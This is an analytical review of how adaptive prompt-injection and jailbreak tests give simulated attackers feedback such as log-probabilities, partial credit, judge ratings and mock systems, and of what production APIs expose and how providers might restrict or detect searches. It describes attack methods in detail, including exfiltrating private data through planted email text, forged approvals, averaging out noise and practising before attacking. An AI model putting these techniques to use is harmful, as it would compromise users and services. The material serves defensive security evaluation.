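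Static tests can also mislead about which systems are safer. With no added defence, the fixed text succeeded 35% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B and 5% on Meta SecAlign, but the adaptive search succeeded 100% and 96% of the time, respectively. Meta's training did slow the attacker, raising the median number of queries from 14 to 37. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed text showed no difference between defences, with a 0% success rate for all seven and for no defence, while the search's success rate ranged from 47% to 81%.

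This problem is likely to grow as models get better at resisting known attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated jailbreak. Attacks that only disguised the request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the attacks that did succeed adapted over several attempts. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that single-message tests ranked models differently from tests in which the attacker could continue the conversation.

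A high success rate in a static test is strong evidence of a weakness if the judge is reliable. An adaptive attacker can start with the same list and then try other attacks, so the static rate is the minimum that attacker could achieve. A low rate is weaker evidence of security, because it may mean only that the list is old or came from the wrong models.

A static test is realistic for an attacker who can't query the target, but it should include some attacks developed on closely related models that the attacker could practice on. If attackers can open accounts and see the replies, the provider also needs an adaptive test with a stated query budget.

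## Security tests that simulate a score for the attacker

A provider that runs an adaptive test has to decide what its simulated attacker sees after each query. Many tests return a number, produced by a component called a simulated scorer because the real system may not give attackers a score. Such a test is useful only if variants with higher scores succeed more often and the final success rate is evidence about the system that people actually use.

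### Why testers supply a score

When a weak attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the system is secure or a better attack would have succeeded. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* (January 2025) gives this reason for making its simulated attacks "as strong as possible".

A score also saves queries, because it lets the simulated attacker rank variants that have all failed.

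Some testers give their attacker more information than any outsider gets. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an internal attacker that tries each variant of an attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator runs the browser agent and returns everything the agent did, along with the agent's reasoning, which is hidden from users. OpenAI says this gives its attacker an "asymmetric advantage" and lets it find weaknesses before outsiders do.

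GPT-Red, OpenAI's later automated attacker, also had a tool for trying out attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the tool can return the target's actions, the log-probabilities of its tokens and comments from judge models. They tested a similar set-up with an attacker that had no special training. It succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each result than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The advantage was larger with many calls to the target. The experiment does not separate the effect of the numerical feedback from that of reading the replies.

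### Four kinds of simulated score

Suppose a tester plays the recipe author, who wants an assistant to recommend the author's cookbook. Because the tester owns the model, they could compute the probability that it writes an exact sentence recommending the book. They could also give partial credit for a near miss, such as 0.4 for a summary that recommends cookbooks in general but not the author's. Alternatively, a judge model could rate the summary from 1 to 5. The tester could also replace the assistant with a mock system, a program that returns results based on assumptions about how assistants behave.

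Of the first three, only the probability requires score access, since an attacker can work out the other two from the reply.

The scores also fail in different ways. A probability covers only one wording of the desired action. Partial credit depends on what the tester counts as progress. A judge can misread a reply, and a mock system can be out of date.

### Google's test of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind compared attackers who had access to probabilities with attackers who did not. In the tests, the attacker plants text in an email or calendar event that the user asks Gemini to summarise. The conversation already contains a passport number, social security number or password reset token. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends this information to the attacker.

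The attacker doesn't know what the user and Gemini have said, so the same attack text has to work in many conversations. Shi and colleagues used one set of invented conversations to search for attacks and 500 others to measure how often the attacks succeeded.

Two of the simulated attackers, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, received the probability of the desired function call. A third, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), received only Gemini's responses. Google had described the same division in January.

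TAP still needed a way to rank failed attempts. The original version, designed for jailbreaks, uses a judge model's ratings, but Shi and colleagues found that the judge had difficulty ranking failed prompt injections. For example, Gemini often prepared the email the attacker wanted but with a placeholder instead of the private information, and it was unclear whether the injected text that caused this was worth developing further. Shi and colleagues replaced the judge with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the response into the desired function call.

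The table summarises the results on Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, over 12 combinations of tool, format and private information. The averages and medians are calculated from the individual results.

| Attack | What the attacker received | Average success | Range | Median queries to find the best text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Responses only | 87.5% | 12.4% to 100% | 3,240 |
| Beam Search | Probability of the desired call | 71.4% | 10.0% to 98.6% | about 31,300 |
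| Actor-Critic | Probability of the desired call | 54.8% | 12.0% to 99.4% | about 5,300 |

TAP, the attacker without probabilities, had the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 combinations. The attacks also differ in how they write and choose new variants, so this result does not show that probabilities are worthless. Actor-Critic is the closer comparison to TAP because both write ordinary sentences, while Beam Search's texts include strings that no person would write.

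### How the probability misled the search

Shi and colleagues say that Actor-Critic's score did not guide the search effectively. The score was the average log-probability per token of the desired function call minus the same average for a typical refusal.

Averaging log-probabilities can hide a single improbable token that makes the whole function call unlikely. Suppose the call is 40 tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and each of the others 0.99, so the average log-probability is about −0.18. A ten-token refusal with a probability of 0.8 for each token has an average of about −0.22. The score is therefore slightly positive, as if the call were more likely, even though the model would write that refusal about 160 times as often as the call.

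The score also rises when a variant makes that particular refusal less likely, even if the model refuses in different words. It falls when the model uses different spacing or quotation marks, even though the attack would still work. Shi and colleagues tried several other versions of the score, including one that used only the log-probability of the function call, and none made the search noticeably more efficient.

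In three of the 12 combinations, Actor-Critic found its best text after 270 queries, the fewest in the results. If the search continued after that, as it did in the other combinations, the additional scores did not help it find a better text.

The choice of attack mattered even more on the next model. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injections, using examples generated with the help of all three attacks. Shi and colleagues then ran new searches against it, with these success rates for stealing passport numbers:

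| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

After the training, the attack that saw only responses still succeeded in more than nine out of ten calendar conversations, but a tester who used only Beam Search would have concluded that the training had almost solved the problem. Attacks developed on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on this static test alone.

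They call both levels of access realistic because attackers can sometimes approximate a model's probabilities indirectly. They also say they tested the model alone. The simulated attackers faced no rate limits or monitoring, and the public version of Gemini has further safeguards. The success rates therefore show how vulnerable the model itself is, not how often an attack on a Gemini user would work.

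### Partial credit for tool calls

A more recent Google DeepMind test gives the attacker partial credit. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin and colleagues built 100 synthetic scenarios in which an agent uses tools to complete a user's task. The attacker plants text in the last tool result to try to make the agent call a specific tool unrelated to that task. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record blood pressure readings.

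The attacker's goals are mostly harmless by design. A model might refuse a planted instruction because it is harmful, but still follow a harmless one in the same place. Harmless goals test whether the model ignores planted instructions in general.

An attempt scores 0 if the agent doesn't call the right tool. Calling it earns 0.4, and correct arguments (the values passed to the tool) earn up to 0.6 more. In the blood pressure example, a call with two correct readings and one wrong one scores 0.82. That score helps guide the search but doesn't raise the success rate, because an attack counts as successful only above 0.99.

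The scoring rule compares text arguments by which characters they contain and ignores the order of those characters, so an identifier with two digits swapped would still count as correct. This probably affects few results.

The attacker was a group of cooperating AI agents that saw the score and the target's actions, but not the target's reasoning. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each attacking model broke within 150 queries, and how many the strongest attacker broke within the full budget of 320.

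| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
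| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 99 |

All the attackers received the same kind of score, but their results against the more resistant models differed greatly. Three of them never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, and a tester who had used only those three might have called it secure. As the attacker, Argon broke 13 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 with the full budget.

Memory also made a large difference. When attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon broke 65 scenarios within 150 queries if it started with no record of earlier successes and kept none. It broke 95 when it could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios.

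Seeing the target's reasoning also helped attackers. With it, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 39 scenarios instead of 27 against another copy of itself, and 8 instead of 0 against Argon. It broke only two more against each of the two weaker Gemini models.

Kurakin and colleagues did not run the attack without partial credit, so we don't know how much partial credit contributes. The scoring rule suggests that it helps least against models that nearly always ignore planted text, which is where the attacker needs it most. Every attempt that the target ignores scores 0, so the score can rank attempts only once the target has called the right tool.

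These success rates also come from models with their external defences switched off. In a separate test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash on Google's cloud service, with those defences on, using 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, they broke 6 of the 80 (7.5%) within 25 queries. The same attacker had broken about 89% of the synthetic scenarios within 150 queries. The goals and query limits also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the defences helped, but it shows how far a rate from a simulated test can be from one measured on a service.

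### Feedback about the user's task

A simulated attacker can also learn whether the user's own task succeeded. This matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, because a user whose assistant fails to book a flight may ask why.

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr assume that the attacker can see whether the attack worked wherever the planted action is detectable, for example because an email arrives. They call it "a stronger assumption" that the attacker also knows whether the user's task succeeded. They consider this realistic when attackers practise in an environment they control, or when a developer tests its own system, but say that an attacker can't observe the task's outcome in a realistic deployment.

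The extra signal affected how discreet the attacks looked. When the search could use it, GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of user tasks while under attack, compared with 80.4% without an attack. Chen and colleagues then took texts developed on a few tasks and reused them on eight others without further feedback. GPT-5-nano completed 40.8% of the user tasks in this test, compared with 75.0% without an attack. The second test was small and used different tasks, but the first result is clearly weak evidence about attackers who have to reuse a text without feedback.

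The search also used a score that did not come from the target. A feedback model compared each new variant with the best one so far and estimated the probability that the new one was better. Its input included the two texts, the attacker's goal and the user's task, but not the target's reply. Without this feedback, the success rate against GPT-5-nano fell from 36.6% to 25.0%. A score can therefore help a search without measuring the target, as long as the model's estimates are good enough. An outsider could compute the same score independently, so using it in a test does not make the simulated attacker unrealistic.

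### Ratings from a judge model

Jailbreak tests often use a judge's rating because a harmful reply can take many forms. During jailbreak training, GPT-Red received a higher reward the closer the target's reply came to the most harmful possible answer. Wallace and colleagues added two filters to stop GPT-Red from exploiting the rating. One rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only requested a superficial task, such as translation. The other rejected attacks that didn't look like a plausible conversation.

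Without such precautions, a search may find harmless replies that the judge rates as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models with people on 6,642 replies to attacks on four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their ratings also had no consistent relationship with people's ratings on a five-point scale, and averaging several judges did not fix this.

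The same study found that later variants of an attack did not consistently produce replies that people rated as more harmful, so the searches may have been following noise in the scores. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the rates were corrected for false alarms. That attack generates many replies and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

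These results exaggerate how badly judges do overall, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. By the study's counts, people agreed with that judge on 1,437 of the 6,642 replies, or 22%, although the study reports the percentages for agreement and disagreement the wrong way round.

*RedDarwin* (2026) found much better agreement. Its judge rated replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Two people agreed with the judge on 95% and 96% of 100 sampled replies, and each counted slightly fewer successes than the judge did. The sample was not limited to flagged replies, and the judge was a newer model. But the check covered only whether each reply was a success. A search also uses the judge's scores to rank failures, and a judge that is right about nearly every success could still rank a 2 and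 a 3 in the wrong order.

The choice of judge can also change which system looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based judge scored the responses. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Mock systems

A mock system costs little to run and gives the same result every time, but all its answers depend on its designer's assumptions. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) compared a mock system with a real model in a study of AI assistants that read a company's security logs. These logs record the web addresses and usernames an intruder tries, so the intruder can use them to insert text telling the assistant that nothing is wrong.

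Pandey and Bhujang tested a real assistant, GPT-4o mini, and a mock one, a program they had calibrated to published findings on prompt injection, mainly to test their software without paying for a model. They ran both on 48 conditions, combining four types of attack, four levels of defence and three tasks.

| Task | Correlation between mock and real success rates | Average error of the mock | Average real success rate |
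|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying log entries | 0.22 | 30 points | 13% |
| Summarising incidents | 0.42 | 27 points | 26% |
| Recommending a response | 0.47 | 22 points | 13% |

The last column, calculated from the individual results, shows how poor the predictions were. Predicting that every attack would fail would have given average errors of 13, 26 and 13 points, smaller than the mock's on all three tasks. Each correlation rests on only 16 conditions, too few to reliably distinguish even 0.47 from zero.

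The mock's largest error was on the oldest type of attack, which tells the model to ignore its instructions. The mock predicted that this attack would hide 92% of malicious log entries from an undefended classifier, but on GPT-4o mini it hid none. The mock was based on literature from a time when such attacks worked well, and developers have since trained models to resist them. A tester who used the mock to choose an attack might have picked one that never worked on this task.

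In one summarising condition, the mock predicted 95% and the real rate was 96%, but a tester could not have known from the mock's output which prediction to trust. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that studies based on mocks are "hypothesis generators", not evidence of how robust a model is. They tested one mock against one model, so other mocks may do better or worse.

Feedback from a simulation can lead to attacks that work in production when the simulation reproduces the real system more closely. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had three goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. After practising on the simulation, it achieved all three on the real agent, though this is a single case.

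### Generous scores and the strongest attacker

A generous score can help testers avoid underestimating real attackers, who may have more time, better ideas or a better model than the simulated one. The extra feedback can partly make up for that difference.

When a test simulates a score for the attacker, its success rate no longer estimates what real attackers achieve. Wallace and colleagues say that one of their evaluations "inflates" success rates compared with real attackers because it leaves out the safeguards around the model. Extra feedback could raise the rate further. The rate can still show whether a new model is harder to attack than the last one, if the test stays the same.

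Even a test that is generous to attackers doesn't give an upper limit on what they could do. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0, first with texts developed on the undefended model and then with new searches against each defence. The new searches did at least as well as the earlier texts in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight. For example, one defence blocks text that looks statistically unusual. The TAP attack got past it 99.8% of the time with the earlier texts, but only 62.4% of the time with the new search.

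An attacker could have used the old text. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make the score noisy or uneven, so the search fails to find an attack even though the system is still vulnerable. TAP used edit distance rather than probabilities, so this problem isn't limited to scores from inside the model. The results could also reflect luck, since a search can end differently each time.

Shi and colleagues therefore recommend testing with both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks. The Gemini results also support running at least one attack that ignores the simulated score. The tester can then learn how often the attacks would work in practice by sending the best texts from every search to the complete product, with its safeguards on, and counting only the attacks that achieve their goal.

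## What production services return, and to whom

A tester who owns a model can calculate the probability of any reply. A customer gets only what the provider returns through its API, the interface that other companies' programs use to call the model. Someone whose email or web page the model reads usually gets nothing back.

### What customers receive

OpenAI's newest flagship models have stopped returning log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) listed them as unsupported when GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood on 25 November, tells developers to stop requesting them whenever a model reasons before it answers. Some models always reason, so what a customer can get depends on the model:

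| OpenAI model or service | Probabilities available to customers | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Log-probabilities, if the customer turns reasoning off | November 2026 |
| Decisions API (GPT-6 Luna) | Probability of every option | October 2026 |

The guide tells developers to remove the request for log-probabilities only when reasoning is on. This suggests that models return them with reasoning off, though the guide doesn't state this. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, doesn't mention log-probabilities.

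OpenAI withholds token probabilities on its flagship model but sells a service, the Decisions API, designed to return probabilities. Birur and colleagues received them to two decimal places.

Older models can return more. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, still listed an option to return the log-probability of each token in a reply. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-4.1 nano, a model from April 2025, also accepts requests for 20 alternative tokens at each position.

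Since 4 June 2026, customers can also request moderation scores for their input and the reply, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A separate moderation model produces these scores. An attacker could use them to grade replies, but like a judge model's ratings, they depend only on the text.

OpenAI also hides most of its models' reasoning, which Kaneko and Baldwin found even more useful to attackers than logits. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, whose example reply dates from May 2025, says customers see only a summary, "for safety". In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still said the reasoning tokens were not visible, although customers can see how many the model used.

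Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities when Zhang and colleagues tested Claude models in 2025. There is weaker evidence about how much of a model's reasoning companies return. According to *hidden chain of thought*, a set of anonymous, undated notes, Anthropic returns a block of the model's thinking and Google returns a summary. It is unclear from the notes whether Anthropic's block contains everything the model wrote.

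Whoever runs an open-weight model can read every log-probability and all of the reasoning, but a hosting company's customers see only what the host passes on. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host its open-weight models through the chat interface to return the raw reasoning. OpenAI's own hosted models don't return it through that interface, so hosts are asked to use a format from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In June 2026, OpenRouter's *reasoning tokens* page described settings for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, so an attacker could practise on all four companies' models through one service.

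### How log-probabilities revealed part of a model

Providers began to restrict access to probabilities in 2024, after *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models.

An LLM's final layer turns an internal list of numbers, the hidden state, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. In symbols,

$$z = Wh$$

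where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ is the layer's table of weights, and $z$ is the list of logits. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In one family of open models from Meta, it has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

This difference in length made the attack possible. If the hidden state has 2,048 numbers, every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 columns of $W$. After an attacker collects lists from 2,048 different prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can therefore find the length of the hidden state by counting how many lists it takes to reach this point. The attacker can also recover $W$ from the same lists, up to a transformation that can't be determined from outputs alone.

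Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers raised the logits of different tokens in turn to bring each one into the top five, and so rebuilt the full list.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they recovered only the length of the hidden state, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. One layer isn't enough to copy a model. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers reported the attack.

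In July 2026, researchers showed that an attacker could still estimate a model's dimensions under tighter limits, when the API returned only one log-probability per token and gave no control over the logits. They used many prompts to obtain lists of log-probabilities for the same set of tokens, then analyzed in a similar way how the lists depend on one another. They estimated the number of layers and the total size from the delay before the first token. On 32 open models, their estimates of the hidden state's length were off by 23% on average. The attack does not recover weights.

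The 2024 restrictions were a response to model stealing, and any loss of scores for jailbreakers was a side effect. Knowing the length of a hidden state doesn't show anyone how to write a jailbreak. OpenAI may have a different reason for withholding log-probabilities for its reasoning models. According to one reply in another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, it has never returned them for these models, starting with the first, o1-preview. Neither the changelog nor the GPT-6 guide explains why.

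### Why the chosen token's probability is not enough

If an API returns log-probabilities only for the tokens the model wrote, an attacker learns little about actions the model didn't take.

Suppose the recipe author wants an assistant's summary to begin with "Buy". It begins with "This", and the API reports a log-probability of −0.105 for that token, or a probability of 0.9. The other tokens share the remaining 0.1, so "Buy" could have a probability of 0.09 or of one in a million. The author rewrites the planted line, and the probability of "This" falls to 0.8. "Buy" may have become more likely, or the model may only have become more likely to begin with "Here" and write an equally ordinary summary.

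Based on the reported probability, the chance that a summary begins with "Buy" is at most 0.1. The chance that it plugs the cookbook could be higher, because a summary could begin with "This" and recommend the book two sentences later.

If "Buy" were on a list of 20 alternatives for the first token, the list would show its probability, but not the probability of the whole plug. The probability of the plug's second word depends on the first word being "Buy", and the model wrote "This", so the probabilities returned for the second word are for words that follow "This". Google's testers could calculate the probability of a function call that Gemini had not made because they could supply the text of the call and read the model's probability for each token in it.

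Even if a reasoning model returned log-probabilities for its visible reply, they would depend on the hidden reasoning from that one run. If that reasoning leads to a refusal, the model may assign the refusal a probability near 1, even when it would comply in one run out of ten.

Customers can still estimate the success probability by counting how many replies succeed. In May 2026, OpenAI's chat interface could return up to 128 replies to one request, so a query budget should state whether it counts requests or replies.

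A decision model has no such gap, since it returns a probability even for the options it rejects.

### The customer and the outsider

Suppose a company builds an email assistant on a provider's API. If the API returns probabilities, they go to the company's program. The person using the assistant sees only what the company chooses to display, usually text. Someone who emails that person sees neither the probabilities nor the display, and learns something only if the assistant does something they can observe, such as replying.

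Removing probabilities from the API therefore affects the developer, and any attacker who opens a developer account, but not the sender, who never had them.

In *Nudge the Judge*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied how often outsiders can get content into a decision model's input. They found 1,711 open-source projects that appeared to use Jev and inspected the 356 most popular. For each project, they traced which outside content, such as web pages, files or tool results, ended up in Jev's input. They then planted a harmless marker in that content and checked that it arrived. They found a route for outside content to reach Jev in 228 of the 356 projects (64%).

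Luo and colleagues then tested 2,273 cases in those 228 projects by running each program with and without manipulated content. The program's decision changed in 1,853 cases (81.5%). They classed 98.6% of these changes as potentially unsafe, but most fell into a broad category that includes wrongly discarding relevant information or letting untrusted information through. All the tests ran on local copies, not live systems.

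Some attacks worked by moving Jev's score across a program's threshold without changing its answer. One trading program used Jev to judge the sentiment of market news and ignored judgements with a confidence below 0.5. Planted web content lowered the confidence from 0.70 to 0.16, so the program discarded a genuine warning. In another program, adding an unrelated cafeteria menu raised a relevance score from 0.19 to 0.21, just over the threshold of 0.2. Jev can return slightly different numbers for the same input, so a change that small could partly be chance. An outsider who saw only that the program had ignored their text wouldn't know how close the score was to the threshold.

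The attacker that Luo and colleagues describe controls some outside content and knows what the program does, but doesn't need its code or Jev's output. Their test tool, however, read the source code, monitored each run, and used the results to write the next variant. The 81.5% figure therefore reflects attacks developed with detailed feedback, and an outsider who plants one text without practising would probably do worse.

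For these projects, however, the tool's access is realistic. The code is public, so an outsider can install the program, pay for a Jev account, and see everything the test tool saw. But they can't see the victim's copy, which has its own data and settings.

### Practising on one's own account

An attacker can thus have score access while practising and no-feedback access during the real attack. Their success depends on how closely the practice system matches the victim's. Suppose a text works 90% of the time on the attacker's own account. If 60% of victims have the same set-up, and the text works 10% of the time on the others, the overall success rate is

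$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

Luo and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the second stage. They took texts developed on Jev in ten of the projects, replaced Jev with each of nine general-purpose LLMs, and sent the same texts. Averaged over the projects, the texts changed 79.8% of decisions on Jev and between 50.7% and 66.8% on the other models, including 60.7% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 54.1% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

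So the texts kept most of their effect on a new model. The match was otherwise close, since the program and the surrounding content stayed the same. Some of the texts contained forged approvals or test results. A model that can't check these claims might reasonably believe them, which could explain why the same texts worked on so many models.

Success rates were lower in two earlier experiments. Liu and colleagues' reusable texts succeeded 43% of the time on new documents, and the texts that Birur and colleagues moved from the Decisions API to chat succeeded 28% of the time.

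An application developer can, with almost no effort, use probabilities inside a program and show users only the outcome. This stops users from reading scores directly from the product, but an attacker can still call the same model through their own account and practice with any scores the provider returns. Only the provider can limit those scores.

### Withholding and rounding scores

The most detailed evidence on hiding scores concerns privacy. *TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the numbers from a decision model reveal facts that the recipient isn't allowed to know. For example, a dispatcher is allowed to know that a parcel is delayed, but not whether the cause was a missed transfer or a sorting backlog. The model receives an internal report containing the cause and chooses only among broad categories such as delay or damage. An observer then tries to work out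 the cause from what the model returns.

An observer who knew the correct category had to choose between two possible causes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across nine decision models, including Jev, the observer was right 51% to 58% of the time when shown only the chosen category, and 63% to 75% of the time when shown all the probabilities and the confidence value. The probabilities leaked information about the cause even though the causes weren't among the options.

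The leak was much larger when the model's options included both the possible causes and a choice to withhold the answer. Levanto Labs' model Sage chose to withhold in 99% of cases, but the response still included probabilities for the options it rejected. In 98% of those refusals, the true cause had the highest probability among the rejected options, so withholding the answer did little to hide it.

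Yang and colleagues also used three of the models to test ways of making the numbers less revealing. The table shows how often the observer identified the cause in 288 test cases.

| What the service returned | Jev | OpenJev | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 68.8% | 62.2% | 76.4% |
| Probabilities rounded to the nearest 0.1 | 66.3% | 59.0% | 67.4% |
| Probabilities smoothed towards each other | 68.8% | 64.6% | 76.7% |
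| Probabilities with random noise | 61.7% | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| Replacement numbers chosen to preserve decisions (WCPQ) | 58.7% | 51.0% | 51.7% |

Rounding helped noticeably only on Clef. On Jev, the observer was right in seven fewer cases out of 288, which could easily be chance.

The best method, workflow-constrained privacy quantization (WCPQ), is based on how the customer's program uses the numbers. If a program checks only whether a probability is at least 0.85, then 0.91 and 0.97 lead to the same action, so the service can return the same number for both. Yang and colleagues tested 18 fixed combinations of task and costs, and WCPQ didn't change any action in them. The guarantee doesn't hold if the program later adopts a different rule.

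The comparison somewhat favours WCPQ, because it could also replace the separate confidence value. The other methods left that value unchanged, so the observer could still learn from it.

### Privacy and manipulation are different problems

Yang and colleagues' observer reads one response to each case and never changes the input. An attacker who wants to manipulate the decision sends many inputs and looks for one that works. Protection against the observer doesn't necessarily help against this attacker. WCPQ preserves the model's decisions whether they are right or wrong, including any that planted text has already changed.

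Rounding could slow a search by hiding small improvements. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1 when rounded to one decimal place, so the attacker couldn't tell which variant was better. The Decisions API rounds more finely, to two decimal places, and this didn't stop Birur and colleagues from obtaining 88.2% of their targets.

Random noise is weaker protection against an attacker who can repeat a query. If the service adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each response, the attacker can pay for 25 queries instead of one and average the responses, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. Adding the same noise to identical inputs' responses would prevent this, but the attacker could still try inputs with trivial differences.

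Removing the scores completely would have lowered the success rate of Xu and colleagues' attacker on Jev by about 7 percentage points, and attackers on chat models can sometimes use written replies instead. Removing scores may protect a service more where successful attacks are very rare.

### What restrictions cost legitimate users

Customers use the same numbers to decide which answers to trust. Yang and colleagues simulated three tasks in which a program could act on the model's answer, pay for a check, or risk an expensive mistake. For every model on every task, the average cost was 10% to 76% lower when the program received all the numbers than when it received only the chosen category.

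With Jev, for example, a program given all the numbers handled 94.8% of cases in one task without human review, compared with 87.8% when it was given only the chosen category. In another task, where the program could pay to ask one clarifying question, it asked in 15% of cases when it had all the numbers and 27% when it had only the category. The cases and costs were invented, so these results show that the numbers are useful but not how much a real company would lose without them.

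The separate confidence value was less useful. Adding it to the chosen category made the protected cause easier to identify for all nine models, by 2 to 10 percentage points on average, but did not reliably lower costs. A provider that wants to return less might start by removing the confidence value, after checking that customers don't depend on it. Some do, such as the trading program that ignored judgements with a confidence below 0.5.

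Rounding can also interfere with a customer's rules. If an operator sends every case scoring below 0.9 to a person, and scores of 0.86 and 0.94 both arrive as 0.9, the operator can't tell which case to send.

Developers have already lost log-probabilities they used for ordinary purposes. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had to stop using them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini asked for another way to score confidence. In January 2026, the developer who started *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted them as a confidence signal for classification. The models returned them with reasoning turned off, but not when the developer also required replies in a fixed format, which many programs need in order to read a model's answer.

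### Detecting repeated queries

A provider can also look for an attacker's search without changing what the service returns. Such a search tries many variants of one input, so its queries tend to resemble each other.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this principle to detect attacks on image classifiers. It reduces each incoming image to a short fingerprint, designed so that nearly identical images have largely the same fingerprint, and compares it with those of earlier queries. An attacker has to keep each picture close to the original, so the attack's queries match one another, while ordinary users rarely send two pictures that similar.

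The attacks tested against Blacklight typically needed thousands of queries, and it detected most of them within two to six. The Boundary Attack took longer to detect because it starts from a very different image, but it still took fewer than 40 queries on average. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded. This held for attacks that used scores and those that used only labels, because both repeatedly submit similar images.

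Blacklight compares fingerprints across all accounts, so an attacker can't avoid detection by opening new ones. But it has to delete old fingerprints, perhaps every day or two, so an attacker who works slowly could still avoid detection. The figures for Blacklight also come from its designers' own tests, and Nasr and colleagues' results on LLM defences are a reason to want independent adaptive tests before relying on them.

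Li and colleagues left text to future work. Detecting attacks by the similarity of their queries is harder for text than for images. A jailbreaker can reword a request completely and keep its purpose, while an image attacker can't replace the picture. Legitimate programs also send very similar text. A company that sorts complaints with a decision model sends the same question and answer options thousands of times, and many of the complaints will be alike, so a detector that flagged all similar text would also flag heavy legitimate users.

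Repeated refusals or blocked requests may be a better sign of an attack, as the UK AI Security Institute's advice to monitor patterns across queries suggests. OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier to each end user, and on 23 June 2026 it introduced a dashboard that shows developers which users' requests OpenAI has blocked. The dashboard helps developers find persistent attackers among their users if their programs send the identifiers.

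Neither approach is likely to catch the last step of an attack that someone practised elsewhere. The victim's assistant reads the planted text once, in a request from the victim's own account, so there is no series of similar queries to detect. The provider has the best chance of detecting the attack during practice, but it can't see practice on an open-weight model that attackers run on their own hardware.
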